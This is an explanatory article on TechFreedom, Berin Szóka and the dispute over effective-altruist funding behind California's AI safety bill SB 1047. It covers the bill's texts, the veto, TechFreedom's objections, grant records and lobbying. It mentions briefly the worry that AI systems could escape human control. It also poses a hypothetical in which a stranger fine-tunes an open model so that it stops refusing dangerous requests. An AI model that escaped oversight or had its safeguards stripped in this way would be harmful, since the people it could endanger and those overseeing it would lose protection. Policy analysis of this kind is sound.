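# Berin Szóka, TechFreedom and the criticism of effective-altruist funding for AI safety bills

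## Szóka, TechFreedom and California's SB 1047

Berin Szóka is a technology lawyer and the president of TechFreedom, a Washington, D.C., think tank that favors light regulation of technology. In 2024 TechFreedom opposed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill to impose safety duties on companies developing the largest artificial intelligence models. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Some opponents objected to the bill's backers as well as its contents, charging that funders and nonprofits tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, had promoted it based on exaggerated fears of human extinction. Critics have made the same charge about later AI bills. Supporters replied that the dangers were real and the duties modest.

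### Szóka and TechFreedom

Szóka studied law at the University of Virginia, clerked for a federal district judge and practiced at the firm Latham & Watkins, according to the DCU Brexit Institute's biographical page, *Berin Szóka*. He then joined the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a technology policy group, and founded TechFreedom in 2010. He told InsideSources that the foundation had closed during the financial downturn, and that he started TechFreedom to continue its work and add subjects it had neglected, such as civil liberties and surveillance.

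Szóka was still TechFreedom's president on July 29, 2026, when the organization quoted him in a release about the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) review of ABC's broadcast licenses. He now covers transatlantic internet law from Europe and is writing a doctoral thesis on the far right's campaign against content moderation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Berin Szóka*. AI safety is a small part of TechFreedom's work. Of the six items on its *Recent Posts* page from September to November 2026, five concern the FCC and none concerns AI.

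TechFreedom calls itself "bullish on the future" and describes progress as trial and error that nobody can design from above. It wants simple rules that address clear harms and can change over time. It applied this outlook to AI in its 2025 comments on the federal AI Action Plan. Andy Jung, the associate counsel speaking for the group, argued that AI is already regulated because agencies can enforce existing laws against harmful uses. He also asked the government to promote open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. He argued that officials should judge such a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what closed models and other technologies already make possible.

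An organization with these views was likely to dislike SB 1047. Kohler (2024) notes in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the bill dealt mainly with how companies develop models, whereas other state AI laws deal with harmful outputs such as misinformation or discrimination. InfluenceWatch's *TechFreedom*, a profile with budget figures from 2020, lists Google and Facebook among the group's supporters, and both Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, opposed the bill. That does not show that the money shaped TechFreedom's position, which fits its general outlook. But anyone who treats funding as a reason for suspicion has to apply that test to the bill's opponents as well as its supporters.

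### Effective altruism, CAIS and the word "doomer"

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members give to global health, where a donor can compare what different programs spend to prevent a death. Others prioritize preventing human extinction. They reason from expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Extinction would also rule out every later generation, and counting those lives makes the figure far larger. AI is part of this concern because some researchers think that systems more capable than people, pursuing goals their makers did not intend, could escape human control.

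The weak point is the probability, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of something that has never happened. If the number of future people is large enough, almost any guess at the probability will seem to settle the question. Members of the movement disagree about how far to trust such calculations.

Three organizations recur in the argument over SB 1047. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is a large funder of AI safety work, and its grantees include the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. In 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The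 CAIS Action Fund is its separate lobbying arm.

The Action Fund was one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047, with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organization that formally backs a bill and often helps draft it. The term does not imply payment, and co-sponsors have no vote. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried the bill.

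"Doomer" is a usually disparaging word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction. A hostile article in From the New World described CAIS as "Doomer-backed" and said the bill served "AI Doom's billionaire donors." Most people given the label reject it. It suggests fatalism, and people who lobby for safety laws generally believe the catastrophe is still preventable.

### What the bill required

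The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models," defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also regulated computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would need about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed to reach the training threshold. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, adjusting it with additional data, became responsible for a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds by regulation, but the dollar minimums could have changed only with inflation.

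Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for the risk of critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, give the Attorney General the full version on request and make senior staff responsible for compliance.

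A second set of duties applied after training, before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. After release, it had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance and report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year from 2026.

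"Critical harm" had four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

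The model had to cause or materially enable the harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, an exclusion close to the marginal-risk test that TechFreedom recommends for open models. None of the four branches mentions extinction, and a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage is far less severe. A legislator could therefore support the bill without accepting the arguments about future generations, though this does not show what motivated the people who drafted it.

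Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce the developer's safety duties. The suit could seek an injunction or damages for any violation, but a civil penalty for breaching those duties was available only if the violation occurred in 2026 or later and caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with the practice of similar developers.

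The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and let them ask a court for an injunction if the company retaliated. It gave injured members of the public no new right to sue, but it left existing law in place, including California's general rule that people are liable for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

### From the February text to the August text

The February 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was rather different. A developer's duties depended on a "positive safety determination." Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability," meaning one that would make a catastrophe of the kinds above significantly easier to cause. If it could, it certified this under penalty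 of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt the full set of safeguards.

| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance or general capability; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; separate thresholds for fine-tuning |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or critical harms | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
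| Filings | Certifications to a Frontier Model Division; perjury penalty for a positive safety determination before training | Signed statement to the Attorney General; no perjury penalty |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, with power to issue standards and charge fees | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with power to approve another agency's regulations |
| Civil penalties on developers | 10 to 30 percent of development cost excluding labor; no showing of harm | 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost; only after harm, theft or an imminent threat |
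| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody or control | Only models and derivatives under the developer's control |

These changes came in stages, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page lists ten amended versions between March 20 and August 22. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March version already allowed a developer that made a good-faith error in its safety determination to remain in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it otherwise met the bill's requirements. The June amendments narrowed the bill to very large models and responded to complaints from open-source developers about the shutdown rule, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

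The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." Kohler reports that some advocates of regulation saw the change in wording as part of a watered-down compromise. The critic in From the New World disagreed, arguing that the Division had merely been renamed the Board of Frontier Models. This is wrong, because an earlier California State Assembly analysis describes amendments that placed the Division under a Board of Frontier Models, so the bill already included both bodies before August. He was closer to right about the substance. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the state kept the power to revise the computing thresholds, and rules for auditors became binding, whereas the Division's guidance had been optional.

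So the date of a criticism matters. Complaints about perjury or a new regulatory agency were accurate in the spring but out of date by late August. Complaints about the shutdown requirement, the protocol or the 10^26 threshold concerned provisions that were in every version, though their details changed. TechFreedom's own best-placed criticism is an article in Reason magazine on the bill's threat to open-source AI. TechFreedom dates it to August 13, two days before the bill author's final round of major amendments.

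### Passage and veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it on May 21, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day. The governor received the bill on September 9 and vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that the bill determined which models to cover by their cost and computing power. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic functions, regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on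 empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities, and he warned against curtailing useful innovation.

Newsom nonetheless agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he expressly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing, and a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. Some of his reasons even point toward broader regulation, since a law that covered dangerous small models would apply to more companies than SB 1047 did. He did not mention effective altruism, the bill's co-sponsors or anyone's funding in his veto message.

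## What Szóka and TechFreedom have said about AI safety bills

No published remark by Szóka on effective altruism, CAIS, "doomers" or SB 1047 has been found, so his view of the funding charge is unknown. TechFreedom took public positions on AI legislation while he was its president, but other people spoke for it. Those positions concern what the law should require, not who paid for a bill or why, so nobody can infer his opinion of the charge from them.

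### Corbin Barthold on doomers

Corbin Barthold, TechFreedom's internet policy counsel and podcast host, has come closest to the subject of anyone employed there. He appeared in a joint episode with *Free the Economy*, a podcast from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The conversation covered language models, doomers, deepfakes, epistemic bubbles and how to make art. The episode notes recommend two of his Substack posts, "AI and the End of the World" and a sequel with a title about AI "coming for our minds and our hearts." The second title suggests a worry about culture more than extinction, though a title is weak evidence of what he argues.

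Barthold discussed state and federal AI bills on his show, the Tech Policy Podcast, with Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The topics for the episode *The State of AI Regulation* included "The AI panic" and "Regulate outcomes, not models?" Another episode, with his colleagues Andy Jung and Santana Boulton, had the topic "600 state AI bills (might be 600 too many)." These topics show impatience with AI legislation and probably with alarm about AI, but they contain no allegation about effective-altruist donors.

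### The case against SB 1047

TechFreedom's fullest argument against the bill is *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, which Reason published on August 13, 2024. TechFreedom lists the article as its own work, but the author is uncertain. Jung's contributor page at Reason lists only a piece about online games.

The article argues that SB 1047 would lead developers to keep their models closed, because they would face complex safety protocols and liability for what strangers did with their models, without concrete guidance on which safeguards would protect them from a lawsuit. Startups would then lose access to models they could build on. In support, the article quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. It also cites a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal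 agency, which advised the government to "refrain from immediately restricting" the release of the largest open models. The report concerned federal policy and left room for later restrictions, but it shows that a federal agency shared TechFreedom's support for open models.

The article does not mention effective altruism, CAIS or anyone's funding, and its objections do not depend on who was behind the bill.

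### Liability for a stranger's changes

The main objection is to the bill's requirement that developers guard against critical harms from "derivatives" of a covered model as well as from the original. The bill uses that word for copies of the model, including copies that someone else has modified or combined with other software. According to the article, meeting this requirement would take "superhuman foresight."

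Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, then publishes its weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. A stranger downloads the weights and spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The stranger then uses the altered copy to attack a regional power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

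The stranger has committed a crime whether or not SB 1047 is law. But $50,000 is far below the bill's $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, so the altered copy does not count as a new covered model for which the stranger is responsible. It is still a derivative of the company's model, and the Attorney General could sue the company.

To win under the final text, the state would have to prove that the model caused or materially enabled the damage and that the company had breached one of its duties. If, for example, the company had never tested whether cheap fine-tuning would remove its safeguards, the civil penalty for a first violation could reach $15 million, 10 percent of the training compute cost, and the state could also seek damages. If the company had run the test and responded to the results with reasonable care, it would have a good defense even though the attack succeeded. It would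 have no duty to shut down the stranger's copy, which it does not control. Responsibility would have passed to the stranger only if the modification had been large enough to cross the bill's fine-tuning thresholds.

So the article overstates developers' liability when it describes them as "liable for harmful modifications and misuse by bad actors." The final bill penalized carelessness, which misuse alone did not establish. The August change to "reasonable care" made this clearer, because courts already apply that standard in negligence cases. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, lists the bill's confidence threshold for safety among the provisions opponents had misdescribed.

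TechFreedom's prediction that developers would withhold models is still plausible for some models. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer and fix a weakness after release. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this to copies on other people's computers, so it has to take nearly all its reasonable care before release. If nobody knows how to build safeguards that withstand $50,000 of fine-tuning, the careful choice for a sufficiently dangerous model may be to keep it closed. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous the model is, and a supporter of the bill can reply that it is the right result when the model could materially help someone cause mass casualties.

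The $100 million threshold would not have fully protected startups either. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* points out that many startups use open models because they cannot afford to train their own from scratch. They would have had no duties as developers of small models, but they could still have suffered if a company like Meta stopped publishing large ones. When a skeptical audience at the startup accelerator Y Combinator raised this worry, Wiener told them, "I support open source." His reply addressed his own intentions, but the critics were worried that cautious lawyers would advise companies against publishing their models.

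### "Critical harm" and the paperwork

TechFreedom's second complaint is that "critical harms" is a "vague catch-all" that courts could read broadly. The Reason article misdescribes the bill on this point. It lists duties to prevent harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable threats to public safety, then says the bill "further mandates" steps against critical harms, as though these were something extra. "Critical harm" was the bill's term for harms of these kinds.

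The complaint would be stronger if it focused on the last part of the definition, other grave harms of comparable severity. Courts would have had to decide which harms were comparable, but the named examples were so severe that the harm from a defamatory chatbot or a biased hiring tool would have fallen far short.

The complaint about missing guidance is harder to dismiss. A court would have judged reasonable care partly by industry practice, which medicine and civil engineering have built up over decades. Only a handful of companies train models on this scale, and their methods change quickly, so a developer in 2025 could have had trouble predicting what a judge would consider reasonable. A detailed list of mandatory safeguards would have been more predictable, but it would have gone out of date and fit badly with TechFreedom's own preference for simple rules that can change.

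On reporting, the article objects to the duty to record specific tests and results, the 72-hour deadline for safety incidents, the annual compliance certificate and the outside audits. The August amendments changed two of these, in opposite directions:

- The article criticizes a yearly certification under penalty of perjury. By late August, as Fortune (2024) reported, a civil penalty for lying to the government had replaced the criminal one.
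- The article says that annual audits would start in 2028. The final bill moved the start to 2026.

The perjury provision would not have covered an honest mistake about a model's safety, because perjury in California requires a willfully false statement. Brookings includes the meaning of perjury in its list of misrepresentations, but the Reason article only quotes the phrase and doesn't claim that honest developers would go to prison.

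Brookings also objects to how critics described which developers the bill covered, and this objection applies more directly to TechFreedom. The article repeatedly mentions "open-source developers" but never the computing threshold or the $100 million minimum. A reader could easily conclude that a graduate student releasing a small model would need an auditor. For a company that has spent $100 million on computing power, keeping test records and hiring an auditor is a nuisance but probably not a reason to abandon a release. The fourth item on the Brookings list, the scope of the "kill switch," does not apply because the article does not discuss the shutdown requirement.

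### After the August amendments

Supporters considered the amendments substantial. In the newsletter issue *AI #78*, thezvi, a blogger who favored the bill, described them as a mix of "strict improvements and big compromises." According to Fortune, Wiener said they took account of many of the industry's concerns and called the bill "common-sense, light-touch" legislation. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, defended the bill in an interview recorded on August 19 by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. He also discussed the amended text with Dean Ball, a prominent critic then at the Mercatus Center, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. The program's host, who had been inclined to support the original bill, thought the new version was less ambitious but probably better overall.

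The amendments did not satisfy TechFreedom. On August 28, the day the Assembly passed the bill, TechFreedom joined seven other organizations in asking Newsom for a veto: R Street Institute, the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* contains the text they signed.

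The letter's closing arguments concern California's competitive position, not the bill's backers. The signatories warned the state against following Europe's "tech-skeptical lead" and said that some of the bill's mandates went further than the European Union's AI Act. They also regretted that the legislature had reduced CalCompute, a plan in the bill to give AI researchers access to cloud computing, to a feasibility study. Criticizing the bill for providing too little public infrastructure is a little at odds with TechFreedom's usual outlook, but this was a joint letter from eight organizations, and TechFreedom may not have cared equally about every paragraph.

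### Existing law as the alternative

TechFreedom was already arguing for enforcing existing law before the fight over SB 1047 peaked. Its list of related work includes an April 2024 newspaper article titled "'Unregulated AI' is a myth." In the 2025 release on the federal AI Action Plan, Jung named the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among the agencies that should enforce existing law. Like Wiener, he called his approach "light-touch."

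The two men meant different things by it. Existing law mostly responds after someone has suffered harm, or at least after a company has deceived or mistreated its customers. SB 1047 would have required developers to test models and put safeguards in place before releasing them. Waiting is usually acceptable for ordinary consumer fraud, because a court can order repayment. It works less well for an attack that kills hundreds of people, because the developer may be unable to pay for the damage and money would not undo it. TechFreedom's best response would be that such attacks are too speculative to justify new duties, but the release does not argue this.

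This proposal is also in some tension with the objection about liability. If California's general rule on ordinary care covers careless AI developers, as the existing-law argument implies, then the company in the power-grid example already faces some risk of a lawsuit, and SB 1047 would have added less liability than the Reason article suggests. If the rule does not cover them, existing law has a gap. TechFreedom could fairly answer that courts have not settled how far a developer's duty extends to a stranger's crimes, and that a statute naming derivatives would have made a successful suit more likely. That answer concerns how much liability the bill would have added, which the article does not try to estimate.

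In the Action Plan release, Jung also made a First Amendment argument, urging the government not to define which AI outputs are "ideological" or biased because such definitions would favor some viewpoints over others. This argument does not easily apply to SB 1047, which dealt with the risk of physical and financial catastrophe, not the political balance of AI outputs. Like the Reason article, the release does not mention effective altruism or its funders.

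Catastrophic risk is a minor theme in TechFreedom's AI work. Of the ten earlier items TechFreedom lists in the release, four deal with elections or political advertising. One is the Reason article, and another is a set of comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology on draft federal guidelines for AI safety and security. TechFreedom dates the comments to September 9, 2024, the day SB 1047 went to Newsom.

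### From SB 1047 to federal preemption

By 2026 TechFreedom's attention had moved to preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Jung assessed the Trump administration's attempts to stop states from regulating AI. He concluded that lawsuits would not be enough, because each can challenge only one statute, and that only Congress can preempt state laws broadly. But in 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

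Jung's account shows a practical weakness in relying on existing law. President Trump had ordered the FTC to explain by March 11, 2026, how federal consumer protection law applies to AI. According to Jung, the agency still had not done so in late June. Companies may already be subject to these laws, but they were still waiting for the main enforcer to explain how to comply. This resembles the complaint about missing guidance in SB 1047.

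The bill most relevant to frontier AI was a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not state laws on how people deploy and use AI. It would probably block much of SB 53, whose duties fall on large developers. Jung considered the draft a real compromise but doubted that it would pass. Without mentioning effective altruism or its donors, he attributed the resistance to a House commission on AI, whose co-chair Valerie Foushee had denounced any preemption of the states, and to growing doubts in the private sector, where Anthropic wanted preemption "construed narrowly."

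## What grant and lobbying records show about SB 1047

TechFreedom argued against SB 1047 without discussing who funded its backers. Other critics focused on that funding. Public records support much of what they said. Donors close to effective altruism funded CAIS and its Action Fund, and the Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. But the Action Fund's largest known donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, not Open Philanthropy. The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim that CAIS wrote the bill.

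### How critics made the charge

An early version of the charge concerned Washington. Politico reported in its 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed technology advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. The article predates SB 1047 and is not evidence about it, but critics soon made a similar argument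 about Sacramento.

The online publication Pirate Wires (2024) ran two articles on the bill's backers. In the broader one, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball argued that legislators turned to groups funded by effective altruists because "they were the only ones who showed up," and that CAIS, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, had drafted the bill "in all but name." He also traced Wiener's ties to the movement through housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more homebuilding, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills.

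The housing link is the weakest part of Ball's case. Wiener was already a prominent advocate of homebuilding, and Ball offers no evidence that anyone tied the housing grants to AI. The grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy shared allies, which might have made an introduction easier.

Brian Chau quoted Ball at length in his newsletter, From the New World, along with passages from his own Reason article. Chau named Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the disgraced cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried as backers of a movement with "hundreds of millions of dollars behind it." He argued that academics and companies had little reason to lobby on AI before SB 1047, so lawmakers heard mainly from one side. He also accused the bill's supporters of presenting an attempt to slow AI research as a bill about bioterrorism.

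Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* paired SB 1047 with a federal proposal from another group, the Center for AI Policy. That proposal would have required permits for AI development and let an administrator shut down the frontier AI industry for six months. The article treats SB 1047 as a milder-sounding product of the same faction and asserts that California's proposed Frontier Model Division could block research it disliked. But shared donors do not show that the two measures had similar requirements, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of the bill, says the bill did not create a licensing regime.

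### The grants

The critics' figure for Open Philanthropy's support of CAIS was roughly right, but a little low. Open Philanthropy's grant records, including *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022), list four grants to CAIS totaling $12,485,288. The first three total $10,618,729. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes much of Tallinn's giving, publishes his grants to the Action Fund and Encode Justice.

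| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and research prizes |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" |
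| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn | Action Fund | $600,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Action Fund | $1,000,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2024 | Tallinn | Action Fund | $1,621,000, of which $1,120,000 was an advance | General support |
| Second half of 2024 | Tallinn | Encode Justice | $50,000, of which $10,000 was an advance | General support |

CAIS depended heavily on Open Philanthropy at first. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances, lists CAIS's 2022 revenue as $6.66 million. The November grant would have supplied about three-quarters of that if CAIS counted the whole grant in 2022. Recipients of general support can choose how to spend the money, within the legal limits on lobbying by charities.

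Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) describes a final payment meant to cover about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy was thus ending its regular support for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the charge. But a year of funding from October 2023 would have lasted through the veto, so the money probably helped keep CAIS running throughout the debate over the bill.

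None of these four grants went to the Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced by the data site Siviq, reports $3.53 million in contributions but does not name the donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its *Initiative Committee* list of gifts show $2.62 million from Tallinn to the Action Fund that year. If all of that money arrived by the end of 2024, he supplied about 74 percent of the contributions, but some may have come later. Open Philanthropy could be among the unnamed donors.

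Tallinn's role changes the charge of effective-altruist funding but does not refute it. He gives to many causes, including teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Chau, who named Tallinn, therefore identified the source of the lobbying money more accurately than Ball did.

### From the money to the text

The Action Fund formed in July 2023, according to Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*, a summary of the fund's first tax filing. It spent $139,139 that year and paid no outside lobbyists. In 2024 it spent $2.39 million, including $501,237 on lobbying fees and $476,914 on legal fees. It had four employees, and its president, Dan Hendrycks, took no salary.

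Nathan Calvin, the CAIS Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires that CAIS set up the group "partially" because Wiener had contacted it, and "we wanted to have a vehicle that could do more direct policy work" (Gorrell 2024, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*). Calvin had an interest in saying that the senator made the first approach. Still, critics quoted this account themselves, and it does not fit the idea that donors built a lobbying group that then went looking for a politician.

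It is harder to establish who wrote the bill. Gorrell says the Action Fund helped draft it, which is normal for a co-sponsor. Ball makes the stronger claim that CAIS effectively drafted it, but cites no early draft or witness and refers readers to Pirate Wires' earlier reporting. CAIS very probably supplied much of the technical content, but the claim that it controlled the text is an inference, and a doubtful one for the later versions. The Assembly privacy committee's amendments in June removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe, let the state revise the computing thresholds and added mandatory outside audits. The August amendments then weakened other parts of the bill.

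The argument about extinction reached the legislature. In its analysis, the committee quotes CAIS's 2023 statement and calls the amended bill a strong framework against a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction." But the committee took that phrase from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, so legislators had a source other than CAIS for the warning that AI might be catastrophic. The committee also drew on federal guidance about ordinary AI risks.

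### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Gorrell wrote mainly about a possible conflict of interest. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety tools company that launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Gorrell argued that its products seemed suited to providing the data that SB 1047's audits would require. Hendrycks could therefore have profited from a law that his own organization was promoting.

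Gray Swan replied that it was not a compliance auditor and would not become one, and that its business did not depend on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) reports that he made the same commitment on X.

The criticism was fair when Gorrell made it. Even a company that never conducts audits can gain from a law that makes its customers test their models more carefully. But Gray Swan is a poor explanation for the bill. Wiener had introduced SB 1047 five months before the launch, and the Assembly committee added the audit mandate in its June amendments. Hendrycks could have asked the committee for it, but there is no public evidence that he did. By divesting, he gave up the financial benefit that critics said he was pursuing.

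### The supporters' account

After the veto, the blogger Scott Alexander published "SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story" on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that a former girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously. He also cited a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology. These stories support the critics' view that people worried about AI catastrophe influenced Wiener, but they describe people persuading him in conversation rather than buying his support.

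Alexander credits the three co-sponsors with many of the bill's specifics and much of its support. One of them, Encode Justice, began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say about AI. Tallinn's $50,000 gives it a modest connection to the same donor. Economic Security, which Alexander calls a generic progressive nonprofit, came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster. He believes that someone made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety provisions. Economic Security appears in neither of Tallinn's 2024 grant lists, so at least CalCompute seems to have had nothing to do with effective altruism.

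Alexander's account was not neutral. Most of it comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, and he was one of six advisers on the main track of Tallinn's 2024 grant round, which recommended $1,508,000 for the Action Fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill on his blog as thezvi, advised on another track and received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from Tallinn that year. Readers weighing commentary on the bill would have wanted to know about these connections, though they don't make either writer's arguments wrong.

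In his statement to the Assembly committee, Wiener justified the bill by saying that the previous decade had shown the consequences of letting new technology grow without evaluating its risks. He did not mention extinction. Ball quotes him making a similar point about net neutrality: "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA." Ball considers this outlook a separate cause of the bill from the influence of effective altruists. If Ball is right, Wiener might well have pursued some kind of AI safety bill without CAIS.

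### Lobbying for and against

No reliable total exists for lobbying on SB 1047 because companies and groups in California report their total spending and which bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each bill. CalMatters (2025) counted about $540 million in lobbying spending across hundreds of bills in 2024, a record.

Google alone reported $10.7 million in lobbying spending from July through September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024), 21 times what the Action Fund paid lobbyists in the whole year. The comparison is misleading because Google was also fighting proposals to make technology companies pay for news, and LAist reports that its payments funded groups advertising against them. Meta's spending in the same quarter, nearly $366,000, is a better but still rough comparison, because it also covers other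 bills, and the Action Fund's $501,237 includes federal work and leaves out staff salaries.

The opponents had more lobbying capacity. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against Wiener's SB 1047, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, and OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. The trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet, which also opposed the bill, each reported nearly $200,000 of California lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Those figures cover many bills and come from the year after the veto, but they give an idea of the groups' budgets.

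Alexander made the same charge against Newsom. He noted that the investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against SB 1047, had given $200,000 to help defeat a 2021 attempt to recall the governor, and suggested that Newsom owed him favors. Like Ball's argument about housing grants, this is flawed because an earlier gift for a different purpose shows a relationship, but not why a politician made a later decision.

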